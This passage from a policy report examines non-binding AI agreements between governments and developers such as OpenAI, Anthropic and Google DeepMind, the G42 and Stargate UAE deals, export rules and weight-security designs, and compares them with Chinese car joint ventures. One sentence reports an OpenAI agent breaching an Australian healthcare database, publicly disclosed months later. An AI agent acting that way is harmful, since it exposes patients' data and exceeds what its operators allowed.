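The governments promised little in return. Australia ruled out preferential treatment in procurement, grants and regulatory decisions, and kept its freedom to make similar agreements with other companies. Britain's first three texts were vague about procurement. Its later memorandum with Google DeepMind has a full paragraph on the subject, which also covers conflicts of interest and rules out any financial commitment.

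The developers gain introductions to government departments and an agreement signed by a minister. Some also gain a say in policy. Cohere's cooperation with Britain on defence might include "informing the development of policy positions". Anthropic plans to offer Singapore policy expertise as the country develops its AI rules, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety*. Governments short of specialists have good reason to accept such help, but the companies offering it will be subject to the rules and hope to sell to the people writing them.

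### What the announcements added

Anthropic's announcement makes it sound as if Australia secured more than it did. The company wrote that it would share its findings on new capabilities and risks and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". It added that this mirrors its arrangements with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, where early access has helped governments form an independent view. Anthropic did not quite promise Australia early access, and the signed text does not mention it, though a reader could easily infer it from the comparison.

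The announcement does not contradict the memorandum, since a joint evaluation is one kind of collaboration, and it may accurately describe what Anthropic intends. But if the evaluations never took place, Australia could cite only a company's web page. Australia was not fully ready either. In late May, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which concerns a separate agreement with Britain, still described Australia's AI Safety Institute as "currently being established".

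The announcement also includes dollar amounts that are not in the memorandum. Anthropic offered credits for using its Claude models, worth A$3 million to four Australian research institutions and up to US$50,000 to each eligible start-up.

Governments can exaggerate these agreements too, since a minister who has just signed a non-binding document has as much reason as the company to make it sound like an achievement. By Verdict's account of DSIT's announcement, OpenAI "has agreed to share more technical information" with AISI, but in the signed text this is only a programme that the partnership "may include". OpenAI (2025) was more careful that day and described the terms as "non-binding commitments to explore". Claridge (2025), in *UK Government partners with Google on AI deal*, reported that the publicity for the Google DeepMind partnership included an automated research laboratory that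 the company would open in Britain in 2026. The memorandum does not include that date, and commits the two sides only to work together to support the launch of such facilities.

Singapore's government asked for faster disclosure than Anthropic promised. K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said the day before Anthropic's office opened that Singapore and many other countries wanted "full transparency immediately" when something went wrong, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*. Sellitto committed Anthropic to telling governments about incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves Anthropic to judge what is responsible. The difference matters because incidents can go undisclosed to the public for months. The Straits Times reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian healthcare database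 in June 2026 and that the public learned of it only in September, when the Australian prime minister disclosed it.

### What Britain has received

Britain's memoranda have had the longest time to produce results, and the least encouraging evidence concerns the one with OpenAI. More than seven months after it was signed, DSIT said in response to a freedom of information request that it had "not undertaken any trials" under the memorandum, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026).

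That reply covers only trials by one department, and the memorandum had not promised any trials. Valliance, the AI consultancy that made the request, may benefit from the impression that the government needs help. Before the signing, British officials were already using OpenAI's models in a chatbot that advises small businesses and in Humphrey, a set of tools for civil servants. The reply therefore suggests that the memorandum had not added much to existing work, but it does not show that Britain was making no use of OpenAI.

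The data-centre plans went worse. Stargate UK was announced two months after the memorandum, and OpenAI presented it as a follow-up. Nscale, a British data-centre company, was to expand its capacity at several sites, including Cobalt Park in north-east England, and OpenAI would "explore" using some of the chips. Computer Weekly found that when OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, Cobalt Park had no data centre under construction and no planning application for one. In July, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project. An earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard on the planned site of the supercomputer.

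OpenAI blamed energy costs and regulation. Bloomberg noted that the company was also cutting back ambitious spending plans before listing its shares. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the British government, told Computer Weekly that the costs and the uncertainty over copyright law were real, but that this looked more like a calculated pause than a sudden setback. The conditional wording supports that reading, because OpenAI had promised only to explore and could wait for better terms without breaking that promise.

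Nscale found other customers for its capacity for a while. Google took over a London data centre and Microsoft leased 30,000 chips at the Norwegian site, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. In October, however, Microsoft pulled out of a separate Nscale project at Loughton in Essex, where it would have been the main tenant, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) attributes the decision to slow progress on the power supply, and a more firmly worded memorandum would not have connected either site to the grid any sooner.

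These projects also belonged to a larger non-binding arrangement, the UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. In December 2025 the UK government (2025) credited the deal with helping to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in the previous month. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the deal soon ran into disputes over American farm products, online safety rules and Britain's digital services tax. By October 2026 companies had abandoned some of the linked investments, and the two governments had only partly revived their talks. Google DeepMind's memorandum includes a commitment to support the deal, which also covers cooperation between the British and American safety institutes. A dispute over food or tax could therefore disrupt unrelated work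 on AI safety.

The other British memoranda have been followed by more concrete projects. DSIT selected Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic says the project builds on its memorandum. Google DeepMind began a research partnership with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on the day it signed with DSIT. The partnership provides for shared data and joint publications. Its first topics include how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and AI's effect on the economy, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

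### Is a non-binding text worth signing?

A sceptic can make a strong case that these documents commit neither side to anything. A promise that can be broken without consequence does not change what either side would get without a deal, so it should not change the terms of a later one. Much of the content describes work already under way. When Britain lost early access to new models in September 2026, it had no remedy under its memoranda. If a partner relied on such a document and started building, the other side could then demand better terms, a problem known as hold-up.

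Defenders of memoranda can argue that a binding contract was never available for the most important things, such as tests of models that do not exist yet. Officials can instead get a named contact, an agreed subject and a reason to ask for a meeting. The GOV.UK assistant and the AISI research partnership are the best evidence that this works.

It is hard to know how much the memoranda contributed to AISI's new research with Google DeepMind or to Anthropic's GOV.UK work. AISI had already worked with Google DeepMind for two years and could presumably have agreed on new research topics without a minister's signature. Britain's texts imply that memoranda have no bearing on procurement, in which case Anthropic's cannot have helped it win the GOV.UK work. If it did help, companies that had not signed one were at a disadvantage. The memorandum may have helped less directly, by giving Anthropic and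 DSIT time to work out what a useful project would look like.

A non-binding text can also set expectations, but only if it is specific enough for others to notice when a party falls short. If AISI had to wait behind a commercial customer for one of Google DeepMind's models, it could fairly complain that this was not "priority" access. The phrase "may include" in OpenAI's memorandum gives no grounds for a similar complaint, because it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. A precise sentence is therefore worth bargaining for when a partner cannot get a binding agreement, and other developers will find it harder to call one unreasonable now that Google DeepMind has accepted one.

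The argument that memoranda leave room for binding contracts is weaker. The British texts are "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so any contract between the parties keeps its full force. The Australian Government and Anthropic similarly noted that they may make separate arrangements for particular projects, which they could have done anyway.

The lack of commitment benefits the partner by leaving it free to deal with other developers. Singapore made agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic within six months, and its government technology agency works with Google DeepMind on detecting scams. A developer asked to guarantee early access would probably want something in return, such as exclusivity or a minimum purchase. A small country may gain more from having several developers compete for its business than from a firm promise by one of them.

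The timing favours the developer, though. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said in OpenAI's announcement that the partnership would give the country "agency over how this world-changing technology moves forward". OpenAI had that endorsement on the day of signing and could use it with the next government it approached. In exchange, Britain got a list of things to explore later, after it had already given its endorsement.

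## How much control and know-how does the local partner receive?

The UAE offers a better test of what a partner gets in practice than Britain, because it has contracts, chips and buildings under construction, while Britain's memoranda mostly list things to explore. G42, the main Emirati company involved, made a deal with Microsoft in 2024 and began building the Stargate UAE data centre with OpenAI and others in 2025. In both projects, G42 provides the site and American companies keep control of the advanced models that run there.

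### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for software developers in the region. Unusually, the supplier was paying the local partner, and the investment gave Microsoft a say in G42's decisions without giving G42 any say in Microsoft's.

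An "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" governs the partnership. Despite its name, it is a contract between Microsoft and G42, which wrote it in consultation with both governments and have not released the text. Microsoft executives described some of its terms to Reuters in May 2024, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*. G42 must check who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese companies train AI models with it. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London, and seize G42's assets in many countries.

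The agreement with G42 is enforceable, unlike the British and Australian memoranda. This shows that a developer will accept binding terms when it needs protection itself, but none of the terms the executives described would let G42 penalise Microsoft for withholding a model.

G42 also gave up its Chinese suppliers. The House China Select Committee's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) reports that G42 had extensive ties to Chinese companies involved in state surveillance and military research. G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, describes these as voluntary steps that went beyond the agreement, whereas the committee wrote that Microsoft had pledged to wind down G42's Chinese investments. In both accounts, G42 weakened its fallback before it had received the most valuable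 technology. The UAE's ambassador to Washington has since presented this as a strength, saying "We are not hedging" on a page of the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Publicly ruling out other sellers may have been necessary to obtain American chips at all, but it leaves a buyer with little leverage to negotiate better terms.

Smith told Reuters that the deal could have a second phase, in which Microsoft would export model weights. He gave no firm timetable and said the companies had yet to work out how to protect the weights. The US Department of Commerce would have to approve the export, although no American regulation at the time specifically restricted the export of AI models.

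In September 2024 the American government approved the export of advanced chips to a facility in the UAE that Microsoft would operate. By Chavez's account, Microsoft runs its cloud and AI software in a closed-off area inside G42's data centres, under the conditions of the export licence. His account, eighteen months after the investment, includes no handover of weights to G42. The partnership had therefore reached local inference. If Microsoft left, G42 would keep its buildings and its own software, but it would have to move whatever it had put on Azure and could no longer run Microsoft's models.

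Developers shared their safety procedures more fully than their models. Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) explains that G42 was adopting Microsoft's internal policies on responsible AI. These cover application design, security plans for training and deployment, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company that learns these practices gains know-how it can apply to its own models and to other suppliers' products. The arrangement also suited Microsoft, which did not want a partner running a carelessly built product on its cloud. Adopting the policies did not give G42 the right to test Microsoft's models before their release.

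### Who does what at Stargate UAE

The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out that news reports often confuse the UAE-US AI Campus with Stargate UAE. The campus is a planned group of data centres near Abu Dhabi that could draw up to 5 gigawatts of power. Stargate UAE is its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* and Chavez give the fullest accounts of who has which role, though the companies have not confirmed every detail.

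| Role | Who has it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for and owning the site | G42 | Whether the site expands, with the risk that it stands idle |
| Construction | Khazna, G42's data-centre company | The schedule and the buildings |
| Owning the chips | Probably G42 | Who uses them later, within US export rules |
| Operating the models and cloud software | OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies | Which models run and who can reach them |
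| Using the computing power | OpenAI | Most of the demand that justifies the site |

G42's share of the cost is hard to determine. Chavez estimated the project at about $14.4 billion in 2025, but Epoch AI now puts the full gigawatt at $37.9 billion and the first 200 megawatts alone at $7.6 billion. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, gave a figure of more than $30 billion. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) applied that figure to the whole 5-gigawatt site, but it fits Epoch AI's estimate for the first gigawatt much better.

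The UAE is also paying for power. State-owned companies are building a $980 million, 1-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centres and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project, according to The National. A power plant can serve other customers if a data centre fails, so these investments leave the UAE less open to hold-up than the data centre does.

A local partner can own the site yet receive only a minority of the chips. Under a preliminary agreement in 2025, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Chavez reports that a fifth would go to systems that G42 operates and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country. Even G42's fifth would provide far more computing power than Britain was discussing with OpenAI.

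The chips were also likely to come with licence conditions. Chavez expected these to ban Chinese technology and staff, and to require logs and access for American inspectors. G42 has since gone further by testing a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. It uses cryptography to track the work done on a cluster, so that American partners can check in real time that nobody is misusing the chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official quoted on the UAE Embassy's page, called the system voluntary and "incredibly positive".

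American officials may learn what Emirati customers do with the chips, but the arrangement does not give the UAE comparable information about how OpenAI's models work or how OpenAI tests them. A partner that accepts this much inspection can reasonably ask for some in return.

Saudi Arabia's state-owned company HUMAIN planned two groups of data centres. Amazon would run the cloud in one group. In the other, HUMAIN would buy Nvidia's chips, starting with 18,000, and run everything itself. The second arrangement gives HUMAIN more control over operations but doesn't include a frontier model, so HUMAIN would have to train one or download an open-weight model.

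### The site in late 2026

Stargate UAE was probably still not running in late November 2026. In an update dated 18 November, Epoch AI listed the site's current capacity as zero and projected 200 megawatts in December and the full gigawatt around January 2028. Those dates are uncertain because Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old. The UAE Embassy says on its website that the wider campus will have 500 megawatts in 2026, more than twice what anyone else expects.

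The builder, Khazna, is more confident. Its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, said in August that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement and that customers would receive capacity in 2026 (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). Jasmin has an interest in reassuring customers, but the UAE ambassador also confirmed in May that the first advanced Nvidia chips had reached the country. In October, The National described progress on the first phase as unclear and everything beyond it as still only planned.

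War has made hosting data centres riskier. The National reports that Iranian strikes damaged two of Amazon's Emirati data centres in March, and that Iran's military identified Stargate as a target in a video a month later. By September the government was revising its plan for the campus, according to six people cited in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The new plan would spread the computing over smaller sites, some underground and with air defences. Each site would need its own grid connection and cooling, and splitting up the chips can make large training runs less efficient. If the danger grew, OpenAI could move its work elsewhere, but G42 would be left with the buildings.

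### A better export status, with a deadline

In July 2026 the US Department of Commerce moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a group of trusted countries to which American companies can send many sensitive goods without individual licences. But the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), still requires a licence for advanced AI chips sent there unless the recipient is on an approved list.

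The list includes the UAE's government agencies, but not its state-owned companies or contractors. It also includes eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on the list too, but only their approval has an expiry date. It lapses on 6 April 2027 unless they have become "U.S. companies" or the department has approved a new application.

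This deadline matters more than the new status. If Epoch AI's projection is right, the deadline will fall about four months after the first buildings open, when G42 will already have spent billions on them. Washington could then ask for more before renewing. G42 could avoid the problem by becoming an American company, but the UAE would then be accepting closer American control of its national champion to keep its supply of chips.

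Approval also depends on the UAE's renewed commitment to match its domestic projects with investment in American AI infrastructure, the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. The US government thus takes part of its share of the deal as capital investment.

The UAE's most useful gain may be that its government agencies can now import advanced chips without a licence, with no end date. A ministry could build a modest data centre and run an open-weight model on it. This would not match OpenAI's service, but even a partial substitute would give the UAE something to fall back on during a dispute.

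The department's November chip rule also narrowed the alternatives for data centres everywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to overseas sites that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. G42 would therefore find it difficult to replace OpenAI with a Chinese developer if OpenAI left Stargate UAE.

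### How weights can be abroad without changing hands

To serve customers from data centers in Abu Dhabi, a developer has to send its model's weights there, but it can do so without giving its host a usable copy.

In a typical design, the developer encrypts the weights before sending them and keeps the key on its own servers. When a machine in the foreign data centre starts up, its security hardware produces a signed report of the software it is running. The developer's server checks the report and releases the key only if the software and the machine are both approved. The machine then decrypts the weights and starts answering requests. If the developer later refuses to release the key, the host still has the chips but cannot decrypt the weights.

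Model weights are hardest to protect while the model is running. Smith told Reuters in 2024 that developers could not yet encrypt weights in use, and that promising methods were at least a year away. Someone who controls the machine might therefore copy the weights from its memory. Hardware that isolates or encrypts the memory reduces this risk, but a host that can open the machines still has more chances to attack them than an ordinary customer does.

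Developers therefore add physical barriers. Microsoft considered what Smith called a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre for the chips and weights, with its own restrictions on entry. The host's staff could maintain the power and cooling without going near the machines. Smith's second phase might also have worked this way, with Microsoft exporting the weights to the UAE without G42 ever holding them.

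OpenAI takes a similar approach in its security policy for country partnerships. It promises to protect its models with hardware-based and cryptographic measures, and to let no person or organisation access them without its direct approval. It also reviews the risks before each deployment and warns that some advanced models may be unsuitable for some locations. A partner that has paid for the chips therefore cannot be sure of getting the newest model to run on them.

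There is a good safety argument for these restrictions. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and a thief could remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. G42's former ties with Chinese companies gave American officials a particular reason to worry. But the restrictions also deprive the partner of a working copy of the model, which would strengthen its position when the contract comes up for renewal. And if OpenAI withheld a model from Abu Dhabi on safety grounds, the UAE would struggle to tell whether the real reason was commercial, because it could not examine the model itself.

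Stargate UAE is a plan to run inference locally on a very large scale. The UAE will probably own the chips, which would give it more control than a country that only rents a service. It could run other models on them within the limits of American export rules, but it could not run OpenAI's.

### SoftBank's venture with OpenAI

If owning a stake in an AI developer brought know-how, SoftBank should have plenty, since few governments could afford to invest as much as it has planned to put into OpenAI. The Japanese technology and investment group was due to have invested $64.6 billion by October 2026, for a stake of about 13%, according to The Japan News' *SoftBank to Add $30 Billion Investment into OpenAI* (2026).

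SoftBank's joint venture with OpenAI is a sales business. When the two companies announced it in February 2025, they planned that OpenAI and SoftBank's side would each own half. The venture would have the exclusive right to sell large Japanese companies a service called Cristal intelligence, which adapts OpenAI's models to each customer's data and systems. SoftBank would also spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products for its own companies. In June 2026, SoftBank added a service that uses OpenAI's technology to defend against cyberattacks (ABC News, *Japan's tech business SoftBank rolls out OpenAI 'patches' against cyberattacks*, 2026).

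The venture has reached the second step of supply, a customised product. SoftBank gets exclusive sales rights, customers, and engineers who know how to fit a model into a Japanese company's systems. If OpenAI withdrew, SoftBank could rebuild much of the service on a rival's model, but it could not run OpenAI's. The announced terms do not include training methods or a copy of the weights. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions trains Japanese-language models, but SoftBank set it up before the venture and separately from it.

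SoftBank may not want OpenAI to transfer its know-how, because as a shareholder it profits from OpenAI's lead over competitors and would lose money if the know-how spread. This is one reason to doubt that a government could get the technology by investing in the developer. A government with a small stake would have little influence, and if it bought a large one, it too would have a reason to keep the technology scarce.

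### TikTok and a stronger host

TikTok's American business is the clearest recent case of a host that could make demands. Its video recommendation system is much less general than a frontier model, but the bargain involved the same three parties. ByteDance, a Chinese company, was the supplier, a group of mostly American investors became the local partner, and the Chinese government had to consent to any export of the technology.

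The United States had unusual leverage over ByteDance because the company had already built an audience there of about 200 million people and, like Vernon's mining company after it had dug the mine, could not take what it had built elsewhere. A law passed in April 2024 required ByteDance to sell its American business or face a ban. China also had leverage because it had added this kind of recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports in 2020, so ByteDance could not simply hand over the algorithm, even to avoid a ban.

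The two governments approved a compromise in January 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *TikTok seals deal for new U.S. joint venture to avoid ban* (2026) gives the main terms. American and other investors hold 80.1% of a new joint venture, including 15% each for Oracle, the private equity company Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just below the 20% limit in the law. The venture retrains, tests and updates the recommendation algorithm using American data, and Oracle stores the algorithm in its American cloud.

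ByteDance still owns the algorithm's intellectual property and licenses it to TikTok's US venture, Legis1 reports. It also kept much of the business that makes money. Reuters' sources had said in 2025 that a division wholly owned by ByteDance would run advertising and online shopping, and would pay the venture part of the revenue for its technology and data services. Some American employees received notices that they would work for a ByteDance company rather than the venture, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)*.

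Vice President JD Vance valued the new venture at about $14 billion. Jacobs, in *TikTok's long-running US saga ends with a deal that averts a ban*, compares this with earlier estimates of $35–50 billion for TikTok's entire American business, including advertising and shopping. The two figures cover different things, but they suggest that ByteDance gave up control over the algorithm while keeping most of the income. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, notes that the result looks much like a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier.

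Even so, the venture received more than G42 or SoftBank did. It has a working copy of the recommendation system and permission to retrain it, which is the fifth of the six steps of supply. It also has former TikTok staff, whose knowledge of the system may be as valuable as the code. It could probably keep the system running for some time without ByteDance's engineers, though that depends on licence terms the companies have not published. It is much less certain that it could design a successor.

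Outsiders have had little chance to check how independent the venture is. FDD, a Washington research institute, says earlier attempts to audit the app for security flaws stalled because there was so much code (FDD, 2026). Senator Ed Markey wrote to the venture's president in May, complaining that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards after more than four months (Markey, 2026). The law forbids cooperation with ByteDance on operating a recommendation algorithm, and FDD argues that the licence probably exposes the venture to legal liability.

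The Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) takes a more favourable view, concluding that federal employees may use the new app on government devices, partly because ByteDance no longer counts as its developer once the venture is retraining the algorithm. The opinion takes its facts from a letter by the venture's own lawyer. Retraining is also weak evidence of know-how. It changes what a system recommends, but an engineer can do it by following the original developer's procedure, with little understanding of why the system was designed that way.

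The case is only partly encouraging for weaker partners. A supplier will license a working copy and let someone else modify it if it would otherwise lose a market it has spent years building. But it took a credible threat from the world's largest economy, and ByteDance still kept the intellectual property. The UAE could not make the same threat to OpenAI, which has far less to lose there.

### Did know-how reach G42?

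The models the UAE has built are the best evidence that it has acquired technical ability. G42 developed Jais, an Arabic language model, with the American chip company Cerebras and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The university also produced K2 Think, a reasoning model. Cabral presents both as signs that the country can compete, and quotes Al Olama saying that the UAE exports its models to countries that cannot build their own.

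The timing makes it hard to credit Microsoft or OpenAI with G42's ability to build Jais. The model already existed when Microsoft invested, and Microsoft said in its announcement that it would offer Jais on Azure. Whatever G42 learned in building it came from Cerebras, the university, published research and its own staff. Cerebras sells chips, so it benefits when a customer learns to train models on them, whereas a frontier developer that teaches a customer to train models may create a competitor.

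Open-weight models have been another source of know-how. The first version of K2 Think started from Qwen2.5, which the Chinese company Alibaba had published for anyone to download. The UAE's ties with American suppliers did not stop it from learning from a Chinese model. Starting from Qwen2.5 let the university improve the model's reasoning without first paying for the much larger job of training a base model. The university has since trained its own base model for a later version, which is better evidence of independent ability.

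G42's staff may also have learned from having to meet American security standards, prepare large sites for advanced chips and build a system that tracks how customers use the chips. Jasmin, who has nearly 30 years in the industry, said he had never seen a project of this size move so fast. This experience helps a country run data centres, but it does not include choosing training data, designing a frontier model or finding out why a very large training run has failed.

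G42 hopes to train a large model on its own share of the chips at Stargate UAE, which would be a fairer test. Even if it succeeded, we would need to know who designed the model and ran the training to judge how much its American partners had taught it. People moving from a developer to G42 would be a more direct sign of transfer than the finished model, because they could bring the unpublished lessons with them.

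Emirati companies with their own models still buy from OpenAI. The state oil company ADNOC already has ENERGYai, a system based on a 70-billion-parameter model that draws on more than 50 years of company data. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in November 2026 ADNOC signed a multi-year partnership with OpenAI and G42 to coordinate production and sales through OpenAI's Frontier platform. ADNOC expects the platform to cut the time needed to prepare some field-development plans from months to hours. This suggests that the UAE's own models are useful for specialised work but do not yet replace OpenAI's products.

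## Have similar bargains transferred technology in other industries?

Neither G42 nor SoftBank appears to have learned from its American partner how to train a frontier model. Carmakers and reactor builders have made similar bargains for much longer, and some of their partners did learn to build the product. For decades China required foreign carmakers to operate through joint ventures with Chinese firms, and economists have measured what those firms learned. South Korea ordered two American-designed reactors in 1987 and was exporting its own design about twenty years later. The United Arab Emirates, which bought four of the Korean reactors, promised Washington that it would not enrich uranium, an example of a country accepting safety commitments in return for supply.

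### China's joint ventures

General Motors suggested joint ventures to Chinese officials in 1978. A foreign carmaker would bring designs and know-how to a company it owned jointly with a Chinese firm, and the Chinese firm would bring factories and workers. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024) describes how the early ventures of the 1980s mostly assembled "knockdown kits", complete sets of imported parts, often for outdated models. The kits let foreign carmakers avoid tariffs of around 200% on finished cars, but the Chinese partners learned very little from them.

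In 1994 the Chinese government banned kit assembly, required the ventures to set up research centres, favoured local parts and limited the foreign share to 50%. The limit was a compromise. Holding half the shares gave a Chinese partner a real say in which products the venture developed. With a smaller share, a foreign company might have stayed away for fear that its partner would demand better terms once it had invested.

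The largest estimate of what China gained comes from a model of the world economy by Thomas Holmes, Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott. The model treats designs and inventions as a kind of capital that a company can use in many countries at once. Nobody publishes how much of this capital foreign companies handed over, so the three economists calculated how much China must have demanded for companies to invest as much as they did. *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (Prescott, 2015) estimates that by 2010 Chinese firms had obtained more than half of the technology they owned from foreign firms. In the model, the policy also discouraged innovation abroad, leaving advanced countries with about 5% less technology than they would otherwise have had.

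The estimate of "more than half" depends on the model's accuracy, because the model infers the transfers from investment flows. The estimate also counts rights to use a technology, which a firm can hold without being able to invent the next version.

Chinese patents offer more direct evidence about the terms. When a Chinese firm and a foreign partner jointly owned a patent in China, they almost never shared a matching patent abroad; either none existed or it named only the foreign partner. General Motors' partner SAIC could help make GM's models in China but could not sell them in the United States. Prescott argues that this restriction explains why foreign companies were willing to hand over so much technology. ByteDance similarly kept the intellectual property when it licensed its recommendation algorithm to TikTok's American venture.

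China could ask for a lot because its market was so large, accounting for more than 30% of the vehicles GM sold worldwide. It also had little technology of its own to lose, and in the model it would have kept the policy even if richer countries had retaliated in kind. Most countries that negotiate with AI developers have equally little technology to lose, but a developer can do without almost any one of them.

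### How much did the partners learn?

Bai and colleagues looked for signs of technology transfer by comparing the strengths and weaknesses of individual car models. BMW's venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with FAW makes fuel-efficient ones. If Brilliance's own cars have better engines than their overall quality would suggest, and FAW's own cars use less fuel, the two Chinese firms have probably gained know-how from their ventures. The researchers could not simply compare carmakers with and without foreign partners, because the Chinese firms with foreign partners were all state-owned and had not made passenger cars of their own before their ventures began.

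The data came from J.D. Power, a market research company that surveyed new car owners in more than 50 Chinese cities between 2001 and 2014. Its surveys covered nineteen aspects of quality, from engine faults to seat comfort. When a venture's model was one standard deviation better on one aspect, the Chinese partner's own models in the same class were 0.098 standard deviations better on it than those of unconnected Chinese firms. This resemblance was about a sixth as strong as that between two models from the same venture.

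To estimate how much of China's progress this explains, the economists assumed that partners closed 9.8% of the overall quality gap in the same way. In 2001 the partners' own cars had 498 defects per 100 vehicles, and the ventures' cars averaged 179 over the whole period. Closing 9.8% of that 319-defect gap removes 31 defects. The partners' cars actually improved by 375 defects, so ownership links account for 31/375, or 8.3%, of the improvement.

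That is a modest return on one of the world's most contentious trade policies, but it leaves out anything the whole industry learned from having foreign carmakers in the country. Chinese firms with no foreign partner also improved, from 348 defects per 100 vehicles in the early 2000s to 133 in 2014. The result is compatible with Prescott's much larger figure, because he and his co-authors estimated all the technology Chinese firms obtained from abroad, while Bai and colleagues estimated only the extra benefit of being a partner.

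The know-how also arrived slowly. The effect appeared only in ventures that began before 2000, and was clear only in partnerships more than ten years old. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so a local partner that learned at this speed would master methods the developer had stopped using long before.

Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2018), in *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, studied manufacturing as a whole by matching official records of joint ventures with data on Chinese manufacturers and their patents from 1998 to 2007. They compared how each partner changed after entering a venture with how other firms changed over the same years. Foreign investors tended to pick firms that were already large and productive, which could have made the ventures look more useful than they were. However, the future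 partners had not been pulling ahead of other firms before their ventures began.

After forming a venture, partners became 7.3% more productive and applied for about 5% more patents. The estimated productivity gain was 15% under a newer statistical method that allows the effect to differ between firms and over time. Gains tended to be larger when the foreign investor came from a technologically advanced country such as the United States or the United Kingdom.

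Small, young and privately owned partners gained the most. The benefit fell as the state's ownership share rose, and on these estimates it disappears once the state owns about 42% of the partner, though the exact threshold is very uncertain. This should worry governments that negotiate through state-backed companies, because a national champion may win a technology deal but learn little from it.

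### Did China need to compel anyone?

Jiang and colleagues also found gains at Chinese firms outside the ventures. These firms became more productive in industries where joint ventures had a larger share of sales, and this effect accounts for about 5% of the growth in average productivity between 1998 and 2007. After China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, firms in industries that sold to joint ventures benefited too. Industries that bought from joint ventures showed no sign of a productivity gain.

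The benefits to other firms in the same industry grew after 2001, even though China had dropped the joint-venture requirement for many activities. By 2012 only about a fifth of foreign investment went into joint ventures, down from more than 60% in 1997. The economists think WTO membership made China's promises more credible, so foreign companies were more willing to bring their best technology. The industries where the rules loosened most do not account for the increase, which suggests that general confidence mattered more. An AI developer might likewise share more with a partner whose courts and security it trusts than with one that simply demands more.

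There is also evidence that joint ventures can weaken a partner's incentive to improve its own technology. A Chinese firm that earns good profits from its venture has less reason to build cars that compete with it. *Joint ventures and technology adoption* (Howell, 2018) tested this using Chinese fuel-economy standards that forced carmakers to improve their technology or sacrifice quality. Firms with joint ventures responded by lowering quality and price relative to firms without them. This is hard to reconcile with the gains that Bai and colleagues found, unless partners learned useful things but had little incentive to apply them. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI similarly gives it less reason to develop AI that competes with OpenAI's.

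China's later success does not show whether the bargain transferred technology. In June 2026 Chinese brands had fewer reported problems than foreign ones for the first time, according to J.D. Power's *Chinese Domestic Brands Prevail in Initial Quality Study for the First Time* (2026). They had six fewer problems per 100 vehicles than foreign mass-market brands and one fewer than premium brands. But the government had lifted the limit on foreign ownership in 2022, and BYD, which overtook Volkswagen as China's bestselling brand in 2023, is one of the firms Bai and colleagues count as having no foreign partner.

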